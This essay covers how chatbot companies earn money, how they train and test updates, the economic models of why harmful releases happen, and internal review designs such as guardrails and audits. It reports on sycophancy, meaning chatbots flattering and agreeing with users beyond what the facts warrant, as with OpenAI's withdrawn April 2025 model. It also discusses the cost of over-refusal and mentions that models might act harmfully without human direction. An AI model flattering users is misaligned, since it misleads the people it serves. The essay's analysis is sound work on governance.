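# How companies that sell AI chatbots weigh profit against harm, and how their decisions can be governed

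## How chatbots earn money, how they can harm, and who decides

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn to write by processing enormous amounts of text. The best-known chatbot is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Its rivals include Claude, from Anthropic, and Gemini, from Google. People use these products to fix code and draft letters, but also to talk about an illness or a failing marriage.

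The companies revise their chatbots every few weeks. Each time, somebody has to choose what the new version should do better, which tests it must pass, and how much evidence of harm would be enough to hold it back. The need for revenue affects all of these choices, and that need is currently large. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), so it spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it earned. Anthropic took in about $17 billion and came much closer to breaking even, though the two companies count revenue differently.

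### Where the money comes from

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, advertising, business contracts, and usage fees from developers. In November 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that businesses and consumers each supply about half of revenue (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, a Chinese news item relaying a Wall Street Journal report). She reported a little over 100 million subscribers and 1.2 billion weekly users, which means about one user in twelve pays.

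Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. ChatGPT Go, a low-cost plan, became available in the United States in January 2026 at $8 a month. The company pays for the computing power behind every answer, so a subscriber who chats all night is less profitable than one who asks two questions and leaves. It needs both to renew. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) argues that people whom the product really helps will want more from it and sign up. That is plausible, but a lonely person who has come to depend on a chatbot will renew too, and the company can't tell the two kinds of customer apart from their payments.

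Advertising is meant to earn money from users who pay little or nothing. In October 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still said he personally disliked ads, according to heise online's *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue*. Ads now appear on the free and Go plans and bring in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. This revenue grows with the number of users, and OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030 assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). More time spent chatting does not necessarily bring in more, because advertisers in most ChatGPT campaigns now pay by the click or by the result. A long idle chat may earn less than a short one about which mattress to buy, though every extra visit is another chance to show an ad.

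Advertising rewards engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. Companies measure it by daily users, return visits or time spent. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised not to optimise for time spent and to put users' trust ahead of revenue. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged the promise about time the hardest to keep, and pointed to Facebook's owner, Meta, which gets about 98% of its revenue from ads. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, offered a cynic's reading of the whole plan, in which OpenAI builds up usage, sells ads against it and calls the selling "access".

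A narrower problem with the promise is that time spent is only one measure of engagement. OpenAI has said that it tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because people return to what is useful. But people also return to products they find hard to stop using. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people use the product more often over time, which is consistent with either explanation.

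About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay according to how much they use, according to the company's share prospectus (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to care about reliability. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, identifies three things in the same prospectus that make businesses hesitate: fabricated outputs, changing usage limits, and the retirement of models they have built on. Rijo also notes that the prospectus never mentions advertising.

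Payment by use also rewards volume, but customers who pay this way see the bill, which gives them a check that consumers on free plans lack. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies balking at what they spend on Claude, and cites a survey of nearly 1,000 firms in which 40% put their cost savings from AI below 10%.

Developers also pay by use. They build their own products on the model, which they reach through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program send requests to another. The company that trains the model may know little about the people who use those products. A retailer that runs a complaints bot wants it to work reliably for the retailer, which may not mean it works reliably for the customer. If a developer builds a companion app that keeps people talking, the model's maker earns more from every additional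 hour.

So no source of revenue rewards only good conduct. Business contracts probably come closest, because the buyer can test the product and reject it. Pricing may change again. Friar has mentioned licensing and charging by outcome, which would tie income to whether the work succeeded.

Whatever the source of their revenue, the companies have reasons to hurry. Anthropic has committed itself to at least $475 billion of future computing purchases and told investors, as quoted by Kahn, that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for them. More than 80% of its current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), so an extra month of review for a new model costs a lot of money. Anthropic's method of calculating annualised revenue also encourages a focus on the short term. It multiplies the last 28 days of pay-per-use sales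 by 13 and adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12, according to Reuters Breakingviews (quoted in Willison, 2026). Four weeks of unusually high sales therefore raise the figure for the whole year.

### How an update reaches users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps the company follows to revise ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an April 2025 version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. By then, the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. Commercial goals can enter the process as early as the choice of that aim, because a more likeable product is easier to sell.

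Companies start with a base model, which can continue a text but has no consistent way of answering. They first fine-tune it, which means training it to imitate a broad set of good answers written by people and by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and the training system gives each one a score, called the reward signal. The system then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

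The weights matter as much as the signals. In an invented example, a blunt answer to a question scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, while a soothing answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If correctness carries 80% of the weight and approval 20%, the blunt answer wins by 0.80 to 0.74. If correctness carries only 60%, the soothing answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70, and the model learns to give the less correct answer even though nobody asked for that.

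That is one route to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate users beyond what the facts or their interests warrant. OpenAI also counts feeding a user's anger and urging impulsive acts as sycophancy. The signal that the company added in April 2025 came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and OpenAI concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable replies. The feedback is still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But approval in the moment is a rough measure of both quality and what sells, so a team that gives it more weight to improve quality can end up training the chatbot towards what sells.

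Staff then test the finished candidate on stored sets of questions about mathematics, coding and general chat, and experienced employees talk to it at length to judge how it behaves. Safety tests follow. At OpenAI in early 2025, some of these were launch gates, checks that a change must pass before it reaches users. Those gates dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack. The company also tested for fabricated facts and deception, but mostly to track progress over time, and a poor result did not usually block a release. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release. Commercial pressure is perhaps least visible when it affects the choice of which tests can block a release, because a company can measure a harm carefully for years without letting the results delay a launch.

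If the candidate passes, the company runs an A/B test: randomly chosen users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. Random choice makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference between them probably comes from the update. OpenAI compares thumbs-up rates, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. All three mostly reflect what people like and come back to. A small test can also miss rare harm. Suppose a new version pushed one user in 100,000 into a crisis each week. A week-long test on 50,000 people would probably include no cases, but the same version would cause about 12,000 a week if released to 1.2 billion weekly users.

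The last step is deciding whether to release the update to everyone. Whoever decides must often weigh a good A/B test result against the unease of a few colleagues.

### Who bears the harm

Users face the most direct harm. Some act on bad advice about money or medicine. Others come to depend on a chatbot for company, or become delusional while it agrees with them, and a few come to it with thoughts of suicide. These harms matter more as use becomes more personal. By mid-2025, over 70% of consumer messages to ChatGPT were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI admitted in its account of the April update that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

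Children face the same dangers with less experience to help them cope, and they rarely choose or pay for the product themselves. A company also has to identify which users are children. When OpenAI planned its first advertising tests, it excluded accounts whose owners said they were under 18 and accounts it predicted belonged to minors. Such protections don't cover children whom the company mistakes for adults.

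Chatbots can harm people who have never used one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors about customers who use its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure. Victims who are not customers cannot put pressure on the company by cancelling a subscription. Anthropic also warned of risks to society as a whole, saying that AI could concentrate wealth and power, or that models could act harmfully at scale without human direction. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warnings are better evidence of what Anthropic's lawyers think is possible than of how likely it is.

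Refusing too much also does harm. A chatbot that refused every medical question would never give bad medical advice, but it couldn't help a parent with a feverish child and a smudged label on the medicine bottle. Someone who mentions suicide and gets a stock refusal may not ask again. Companies can often reduce harm better by improving answers than by restricting topics. For example, they can make a model less sycophantic without blocking any topic. Because refusals also annoy paying customers, it is harder to judge the motives of a manager who argues for fewer of them. The manager may sincerely want to protect users, revenue, or both.

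### Four questions for a governance framework

A governance framework for these decisions is a set of standing rules on what counts as harm, who measures it, who may stop a release, and who is accountable for the result.

Defining harm comes first because staff seldom test for harms that nobody has named. OpenAI had people researching emotional reliance before April 2025, but that research was not yet part of its release process. The choice of who measures also matters. When OpenAI expanded its advertising in August 2026, it reported that its measures of trust had "remained strong". OpenAI had chosen the measures and collected the results itself, and its announcement gave no figures. The claim may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

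Stop authority is the power of a named person or body to prevent or reverse a release. Advice is much weaker, since a manager can accept that it has some merit and still go ahead. Responsibility after a release might fall to an executive or the board inside the company, or to a regulator or court outside it. The law can widen what directors must consider. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Such a broad duty doesn't specify who can stop a particular update from being released.

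### What each kind of evidence can show

Companies make most of these decisions in private, so the evidence about them is incomplete and comes from several kinds of sources. Economic theory can explain why a company with decent intentions might release a harmful product, but not how often this happens. Proposed designs for internal review show what a company could do instead, but they don't prove that staff under deadline would follow them.

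Controlled experiments provide the best evidence of cause. Researchers can train one model to please users and another not to, or put an advertisement in some answers and not others, and compare the results. These experiments resemble ordinary life less closely than studies of real users do. But in studies of real users, people who are already unwell may turn to chatbots more, so researchers cannot tell from a link between heavy use and distress which came first.

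Reconstructions of particular launches can show who inside a company knew what and when, but they often depend on what the company chose to publish. Interviews with staff reveal informal pressure that no document records, but usually come from the few people who were willing to talk. Charters and safety frameworks, the published policies on which risks a company tests for and how it will respond, establish what the company has promised but not whether it keeps those promises. Court cases can make internal documents public and put a monetary value on harm, but they start only after someone claims to have been harmed, and a settlement can end a case before a judge or jury rules on the facts.

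## Economic theory: why a well-meaning company may still release a harmful product

An update to a chatbot might earn its maker $60 million a year and cause $150 million a year in expected harm. Expected harm is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1.5 billion disaster in a given year counts as $150 million. If we assume for simplicity that the company's earnings are the update's only net benefit, releasing it leaves society $90 million a year worse off.

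The company may still profit from the release because it doesn't pay for all the harm. Let s be the share it pays for through compensation, fines and lost customers. The company profits whenever $60 million is more than s × $150 million, that is, whenever s is below 40%. Economists call the rest of the harm an externality, a cost that a business imposes on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without the consent of the person shown. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't included in the cost of developing the product.

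Leaders who care about people will give weight to some harm that the company never pays for, so they will act as if s were higher. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that this is normal, because companies consist of people who care what their products do, and that a model of a company that seeks only profit therefore describes a worst case. But the leaders of a large company don't make most product decisions themselves.

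### A manager who gets credit for growth

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The employer pays a fixed salary plus a rate, α, for each unit of measured performance. The employee puts more effort into task i until

αᵢ = Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is the personal cost of a little more effort on that task. In other words, people work at something until the extra pay no longer makes up for the extra strain.

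If an hour of work is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, the employee will divide the day between two tasks only if both pay the same rate. If the employer can't measure one task, its rate is zero, and any bonus on the other leads the employee to put all their effort there. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder who renovates a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure the builder's attention to detail. If a careless job is worth nothing to the owner, the best contract contains no bonus for punctuality. They also discuss teachers whose pay depends on test scores, and mention one in South Carolina who in 1989 gave pupils answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating.

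Effort is usually harder to shift than that, and a more general formula for the best bonus on the measurable task allows for it:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measurable and unmeasurable tasks, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring each task becomes when the employee works more on the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort the employee takes away from the unmeasurable task for each extra unit spent on the measurable one. The second bracket makes the bonus smaller when the employee dislikes risk (r) and the measurement is noisy (σ²). If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 15 and the ratio is 0.6, the first bracket is 10 − 15 × 0.6 = 1. Ignoring risk, the best bonus is then a tenth of what it would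 be if the tasks did not compete for effort.

At a chatbot company, an A/B test shows growth within weeks but may not show rare harm in that time. A product manager who gets credit for the $60 million and no blame for the harm behaves as if s were zero. That manager would release the update even if courts made the company pay for all the harm and the company lost $90 million a year as a result. So liability changes such decisions only if the company passes the cost on to the people who make them or gives the decisions to someone else.

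Paying the manager a fixed salary would help. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a fair amount of work without a bonus, and will then divide their time as the employer prefers. At a real company, promotions and prestige would also have to stop depending on growth. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer does better to give the hard-to-measure tasks to one person and the easy-to-measure ones to another, who can then have strong incentives without neglecting other work. This is an economic argument for separate safety staff. However, they warn that some tasks can't be separated, because a worker may always be able to work faster by taking less care. Chatbot training looks like such a case, since whoever sets the weights on the reward signals affects both growth and harm. In the model, the person with the hard-to-measure tasks also gets weaker incentives and does less work,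 which suggests that a separate safety team might put in less effort than the staff responsible for growth.

Some evidence supports the general idea. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronic components companies, which tended to employ their own sales staff rather than independent agents in districts where they found individual sales hard to measure. That fits the theory, though selling components is very different from deciding how a chatbot should talk to someone in distress.

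### When longer use means less benefit

A company could abolish growth bonuses and still misjudge an update, because it learns what users want mostly by watching what they do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. They assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so any harm in their model comes from misreading users, not from greed.

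Their user looks at a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item there is a chance q that it still wants more. There is also a chance p, which they call "moreishness", that the item triggers an impulse to take another one regardless. On average:

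benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time the user wants to spend. The second covers the time after that, when the user continues on impulse and loses W per item. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away.

When v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, a user facing p = 0 looks at five items and gains 5 units of benefit. If the platform raises p to 0.8, the session grows to nine items and the benefit falls to 1. At p = 5/6 the session reaches ten items and the benefit is zero, and beyond that point the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if a platform can change only moreishness (p), the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

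Suppose instead that the platform leaves p at zero and offers content that holds the user's considered interest for longer, so that q rises to 0.9. The session again lasts ten items, but the benefit is now 10. An A/B test that measures only session length would show the same result for this update as for the one that gave the user no benefit. Removing everything that appeals to impulse is not a reliable fix, because such content is sometimes also more valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a moderate amount of it can then leave users better off.

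OpenAI tracks whether people come back and has promised not to optimise for time spent. The model gives some support for tracking return visits, because the user's reflective side decides whether to start a session and does so only if it expects to benefit. But a return visit shows only that the expected benefit is above zero. The user at p = 0.8 has lost four-fifths of the original benefit and still comes back. Return visits are even weaker evidence of benefit if people also open the app on impulse, which seems likely when it is on their phone.

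Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about social media, but sycophancy could well make a chatbot moreish, meaning that using it makes people want to use it more. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, reports that several participants called the chatbot a yes-man, and that people who recognised the flattery were still drawn to it. One wished that the chatbot would "fight with me a little bit more". These accounts show that some users feel a conflict between what draws them in and what they want, but not how many do.

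In the invented example, a company that misreads longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction might estimate the harm at $50 million instead of $150 million. It would then release the update even if it expected to pay for all of the harm.

### What a rival changes

Now suppose a competitor will release something similar if the company holds the update back, taking $30 million a year of its business. Releasing earns the company $60 million and avoids that $30 million loss, so it releases whenever s × $150 million is less than $90 million, or s is below 60%. At s = 50%, it expects to pay $75 million for harm, so releasing loses it $15 million. It would hold the update back if it had no rival, but it now releases to avoid losing $30 million, even though the update and its concern for users are the same in both cases.

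*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far rivalry could push teams racing to build the first powerful AI to neglect safety. Each of n teams has an ability between 0 and μ and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for ability minus care wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its level of care and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth zero to every team. When μ is large, ability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by taking less care. The model also includes enmity, e, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

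If no team knows how able it or any other team is, each settles on

care = μ/(e × n)

or on full care if μ is at least e × n. To see why, consider a team that cuts its care by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e × care to it. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, which gives the formula.

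With μ and e both at 1, two teams take half the possible care and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams mind each other's success only half as much, they take full care and the chance of disaster falls to zero. If the two original teams know each other's abilities, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because a team with a narrow lead would lose it by taking much care.

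Chatbot companies compete repeatedly rather than in a single race, since they release something every few weeks and can withdraw it. Askell and colleagues also doubt that being first is always an advantage, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and often do better. If that were true of chatbots, the $30 million loss would shrink towards zero. However, Anthropic's reliance on models only a few months old suggests that being late is expensive.

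Companies that watch each other over a long period may also restrain each other. After several laboratory leaders supported slowing down in September 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examined when two profit-seeking firms would do so without government intervention. In its model, either firm can speed up or pause at any time, and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. If the risk of disaster is high enough, restraint is a stable outcome and racing is not. If the risk is low, the firms race, and at intermediate levels of risk either can happen. This result is fairly reassuring about disasters that would destroy the companies themselves, but less so about harm to scattered users, which costs each company little and so resembles the low-risk case.

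Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that more information about capabilities made the race more dangerous. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other over time, so a firm that speeds up openly has to consider how its rival will respond.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three laboratories, each of which takes into account only a third of the danger it adds. They pass through a critical period of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 under a rule binding all three. One laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. In the example of the invented update, a rule that also stops the rival likewise removes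 the $30 million loss, and the company again holds back at s = 50%. Gan's figures depend heavily on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed come from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed pace. The calculation is therefore better evidence that rivalry speeds up development than of the size of that effect.

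People may not weigh risk as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players bore that risk themselves, as a company would at s = 100%, and still often chose unsafe development. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this was weaker. These patterns come from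 analyses done after the data had failed to support the original hypotheses, and players in an online game, unlike companies, have no lawyers or colleagues who might object. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that making companies pay for harm will reduce risk-taking in a race as much as the models predict.

### When safety pays

Many economists would reply that markets already give companies good reasons to be careful. Askell and colleagues explain that customers who know how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it. An unsafe release can also damage the company's reputation and lead to lawsuits or new regulation. All of these raise s. Askell and colleagues doubt that these incentives are strong enough for AI, because customers can't inspect a complex model, just as they can't inspect the software in an aeroplane.

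Business customers are better placed than most to reward a provider for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing firms that build on one company's language model and bear the cost of its accidents, such as a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. These firms will pay more for a safer model, so its provider can profit from safety even without being liable. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, although having more rivals also lowers each firm's profits and therefore its safety spending.

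The provider may spend too little on safety, because it has to bargain over its fee and captures only part of the value it creates. If extra safety training were worth $10 million to the travel agencies but the provider could collect only $4 million of that, it would not spend $5 million on the training. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes and competition between providers, and its main measure of welfare omits the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. So the result supports the optimists mainly where the buyer also pays for accidents.

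Evidence from other industries suggests that reputation works in much the same way. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost market value when they broke environmental laws, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them, so damage to reputation added little. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed this and found the same in more recent data. The loss of reputation is much larger when companies defraud investors. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, a study of companies that misstated their accounts, puts it at more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. This is probably because investors, customers and suppliers change their terms when they learn that a company has deceived them, while people who live near a polluted river may never have bought anything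 from the polluter. Chatbot users are somewhere in between, because they are customers, but those who enjoy flattery may not notice any harm.

Staff can object to a harmful release even when customers don't. Askell and colleagues note that technology workers have shown that they care about the social effects of what they build, and a company that loses its best researchers over a reckless release will have a worse next model. This pressure works only when staff know about the harm and are hard to replace.

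Insurance could make companies pay for risk before any harm occurs, because those with riskier products would pay higher premiums. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one expert proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, which would give it a reason to police the other members. The idea seems promising for ordinary accidents, but only one expert proposed it, and it might not cover the catastrophes that Anthropic warned investors about.

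Unlike reputation, liability can make a company pay people who were never its customers. But a victim has to find out that a chatbot played a part and then prove that it caused the harm, so a company may expect to pay little for harm that is hard to trace.

Companies can also argue that revenue pays for safety research. This is true, but it could justify almost any profitable release, so the amounts matter. Suppose the company spends $6 million of its $60 million on safety work. That leaves $54 million of gain against $150 million of harm, so each dollar spent on safety would have to prevent $16 of harm elsewhere for society to break even. Some research may be that valuable, but the company would still need to show that it would not have done the work without this update.

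None of these models gives the value of s for a real update, the true harm, or the loss to a rival. The optimists are right where buyers notice harm quickly, bear it themselves and can take their business elsewhere, and the company holds its managers responsible for the cost. For example, a retailer whose complaints bot invents a refund policy will hear about it within days, and so will the company that supplied the model. The pessimists are right where harm is slow, hard to trace or borne by outsiders, and a competitor is ready to take the company's customers.

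## Proposed designs for internal review and the power to stop a release

A company has two main ways to keep a manager's growth targets from determining what it releases. It can set rules in advance for how staff compare revenue with harm, and it can give part of the decision to people who gain nothing from the release. Researchers have proposed many versions of both, mostly borrowed from banking, aviation and medicine. Hardly anyone has tested them inside an AI company, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning and analogy.

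### Rules for deciding

The simplest rule is to add up the expected gains and harms and release the product if the gains are larger. Because benefits to people count as well as harms, this rule would not block a useful medical chatbot over a few bad answers. If the company counts everybody's gains and losses, it rejects the hypothetical update from the last section, which earns $60 million a year and causes $150 million of expected harm. But the company makes the estimates, and the update would pass if it honestly estimated the harm at $50 million or counted only the third of the harm that it expects to pay for.

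In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge this method poorly suited to decisions where safety is at stake and uncertainty is high, partly because it handles harms that can't be quantified poorly. A teenager's dependence on a chatbot is one such harm. The revenue forecast comes from an A/B test and looks exact, so people in a meeting will probably give it more weight than they should.

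A fixed limit rules out some outcomes however much money they would bring in. Ziosi and colleagues give examples from other industries. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must usually reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so cost counts only in the middle band.

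Chatbot companies lack the accident records they would need to set such numbers. Most instead set limits on a model's abilities, such as its ability to help with a cyberattack. These limits are poor at catching harms that don't come from greater ability. A new version that flatters users would pass if it were no more capable than the old one, which it may not be. Limits also become negotiable if a company may offset one risk against another. Some safety standards accept a higher risk in one place if risk falls by the same amount elsewhere. Under that rule, a company could justify more emotional dependence among users by reducing coding errors.

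Guardrail metrics bring a fixed limit into the A/B test. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule that the music service Spotify uses. A team names its success metrics, which it hopes to improve, and its guardrail metrics, each with a margin ε, the largest worsening that the company will tolerate. If δ is the true change in a metric and higher is better, Spotify's system recommends release only when the data give good evidence that

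δ > 0 for at least one success metric, and

δ > −ε for every guardrail metric.

It also checks that no metric has clearly worsened and that the experiment itself ran properly.

Under the guardrail condition, an update passes only if the data show that it worsens the metric by less than a set margin. An ordinary test blocks an update only if the data show harm, so a harmful update can pass because the trial was too small to detect the harm. Suppose the margin is one extra crisis per 100,000 users a week, and a week's trial on 50,000 people produces none. Ignoring crises that would have happened anyway, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 50,000, or six per 100,000, so the update fails the guardrail test. It would pass only after about 300,000 people had used it for a week without a crisis.

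Using more metrics also makes errors more likely. If a team lists five independent success metrics and accepts a 5% chance of a fluke on each, there is a 23% chance that at least one will seem to improve by luck. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore require stronger evidence for each success metric. Guardrails don't need this adjustment, because the update must pass all of them, but each added guardrail makes a harmless update more likely to fail. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Larger trials would correct this, but a team in a hurry may prefer to drop a guardrail.

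Guardrails protect only what the company chooses to measure. In an example from Spotify, the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, which protects one part of the business from another but does not protect listeners. The margins allowed for each update also add up. If each update may worsen a measure of dependence by 5% from the previous version, ten updates can worsen it by 63% without any of them failing the check. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" problem, which a company could avoid by comparing every update with the same starting point.

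Some guardrails are also not strict limits. *AgentX* (2026) describes an automated system for improving an industrial recommender, the kind of program that picks what users see next. Its guardrails let a gain on one metric offset a loss on another. The system sends most breaches to human reviewers and blocks an update automatically only when a metric deteriorates severely. This keeps good updates from being rejected, but it again allows revenue gains to offset harm.

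A company can extend the burden of proof from single metrics to the whole release. The product team then has to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the product is safe enough for a particular use. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) applies a similar idea to automated checks on AI systems that look up documents before answering. In its design, missing evidence can send a release to human reviewers but never let it pass. Failure on a fixed list of safety metrics blocks the release even if someone has mistakenly set those metrics to "observe only".

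This rule deals best with harm that nobody has seen yet, but it also has the greatest drawbacks. It delays useful updates, including some that would make a chatbot safer. Ziosi and colleagues add that engineers developed safety cases for mature technology. They also write that a safety case can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. A team that must argue for its own product will also look hardest for evidence in the product's favour.

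The rules work better together. A company could set fixed limits for the most serious harms and guardrails for harms that a trial can measure, then weigh gains against harms only for updates that pass both. Someone must still choose the limits and interpret the results, and how well the system works depends heavily on whom that person works for.

### Three lines of defence

Banks commonly divide this work into three lines of defence, and *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could do the same. The first line is the product team. Its managers know the product best and can change it. They are responsible for its risks as well as its success, and they report through their superiors to a senior executive such as the chief technology officer.

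Risk and compliance staff form the second line. They help, monitor and challenge the product team. Their head, the chief risk officer, reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. Internal auditors, the third line, check the work of both groups and report to the board's audit committee.

The division is meant to close gaps, such as when two teams each assume that the other is testing for emotional dependence. Schuett also collects criticisms of how it has worked in banking. Risk staff may see only what the product team chooses to show them, and may lack the expertise to question it. If they work closely with people whose success depends on profit, they can come to share those people's attitude to risk. Extra checkers may also make everyone less careful, because each relies on the others.

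In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. This is partly because researchers can't realistically make randomly chosen companies reorganise for an experiment.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors give a board a source of information about management's decisions other than product and risk staff, who work for management. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a team would do at a company that builds the most advanced models. A chief audit executive would lead the team and propose a plan, usually for the next 12 months, for the board to approve. The plan would focus on the risks that remain largest after existing safeguards. A sample plan allots 100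 days to auditing the company's tests for dangerous cyber skills, 100 to its filters for harmful answers, and 80 to its incident response.

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it, or the way the company governs both. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can hold up a release, and produces results that go out of date quickly. Auditing the systems shows whether, for example, staff would notice misuse. A governance audit examines who makes decisions, what information they use, and who can overrule them. It is the cheapest and least disruptive of the three, but a company with good paperwork can pass without deserving to. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies but left known security flaws unrepaired before its 2017 data breach.

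Auditors on the company's staff know the company and can handle its secrets safely, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and may be selling it other services. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible option is a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed.

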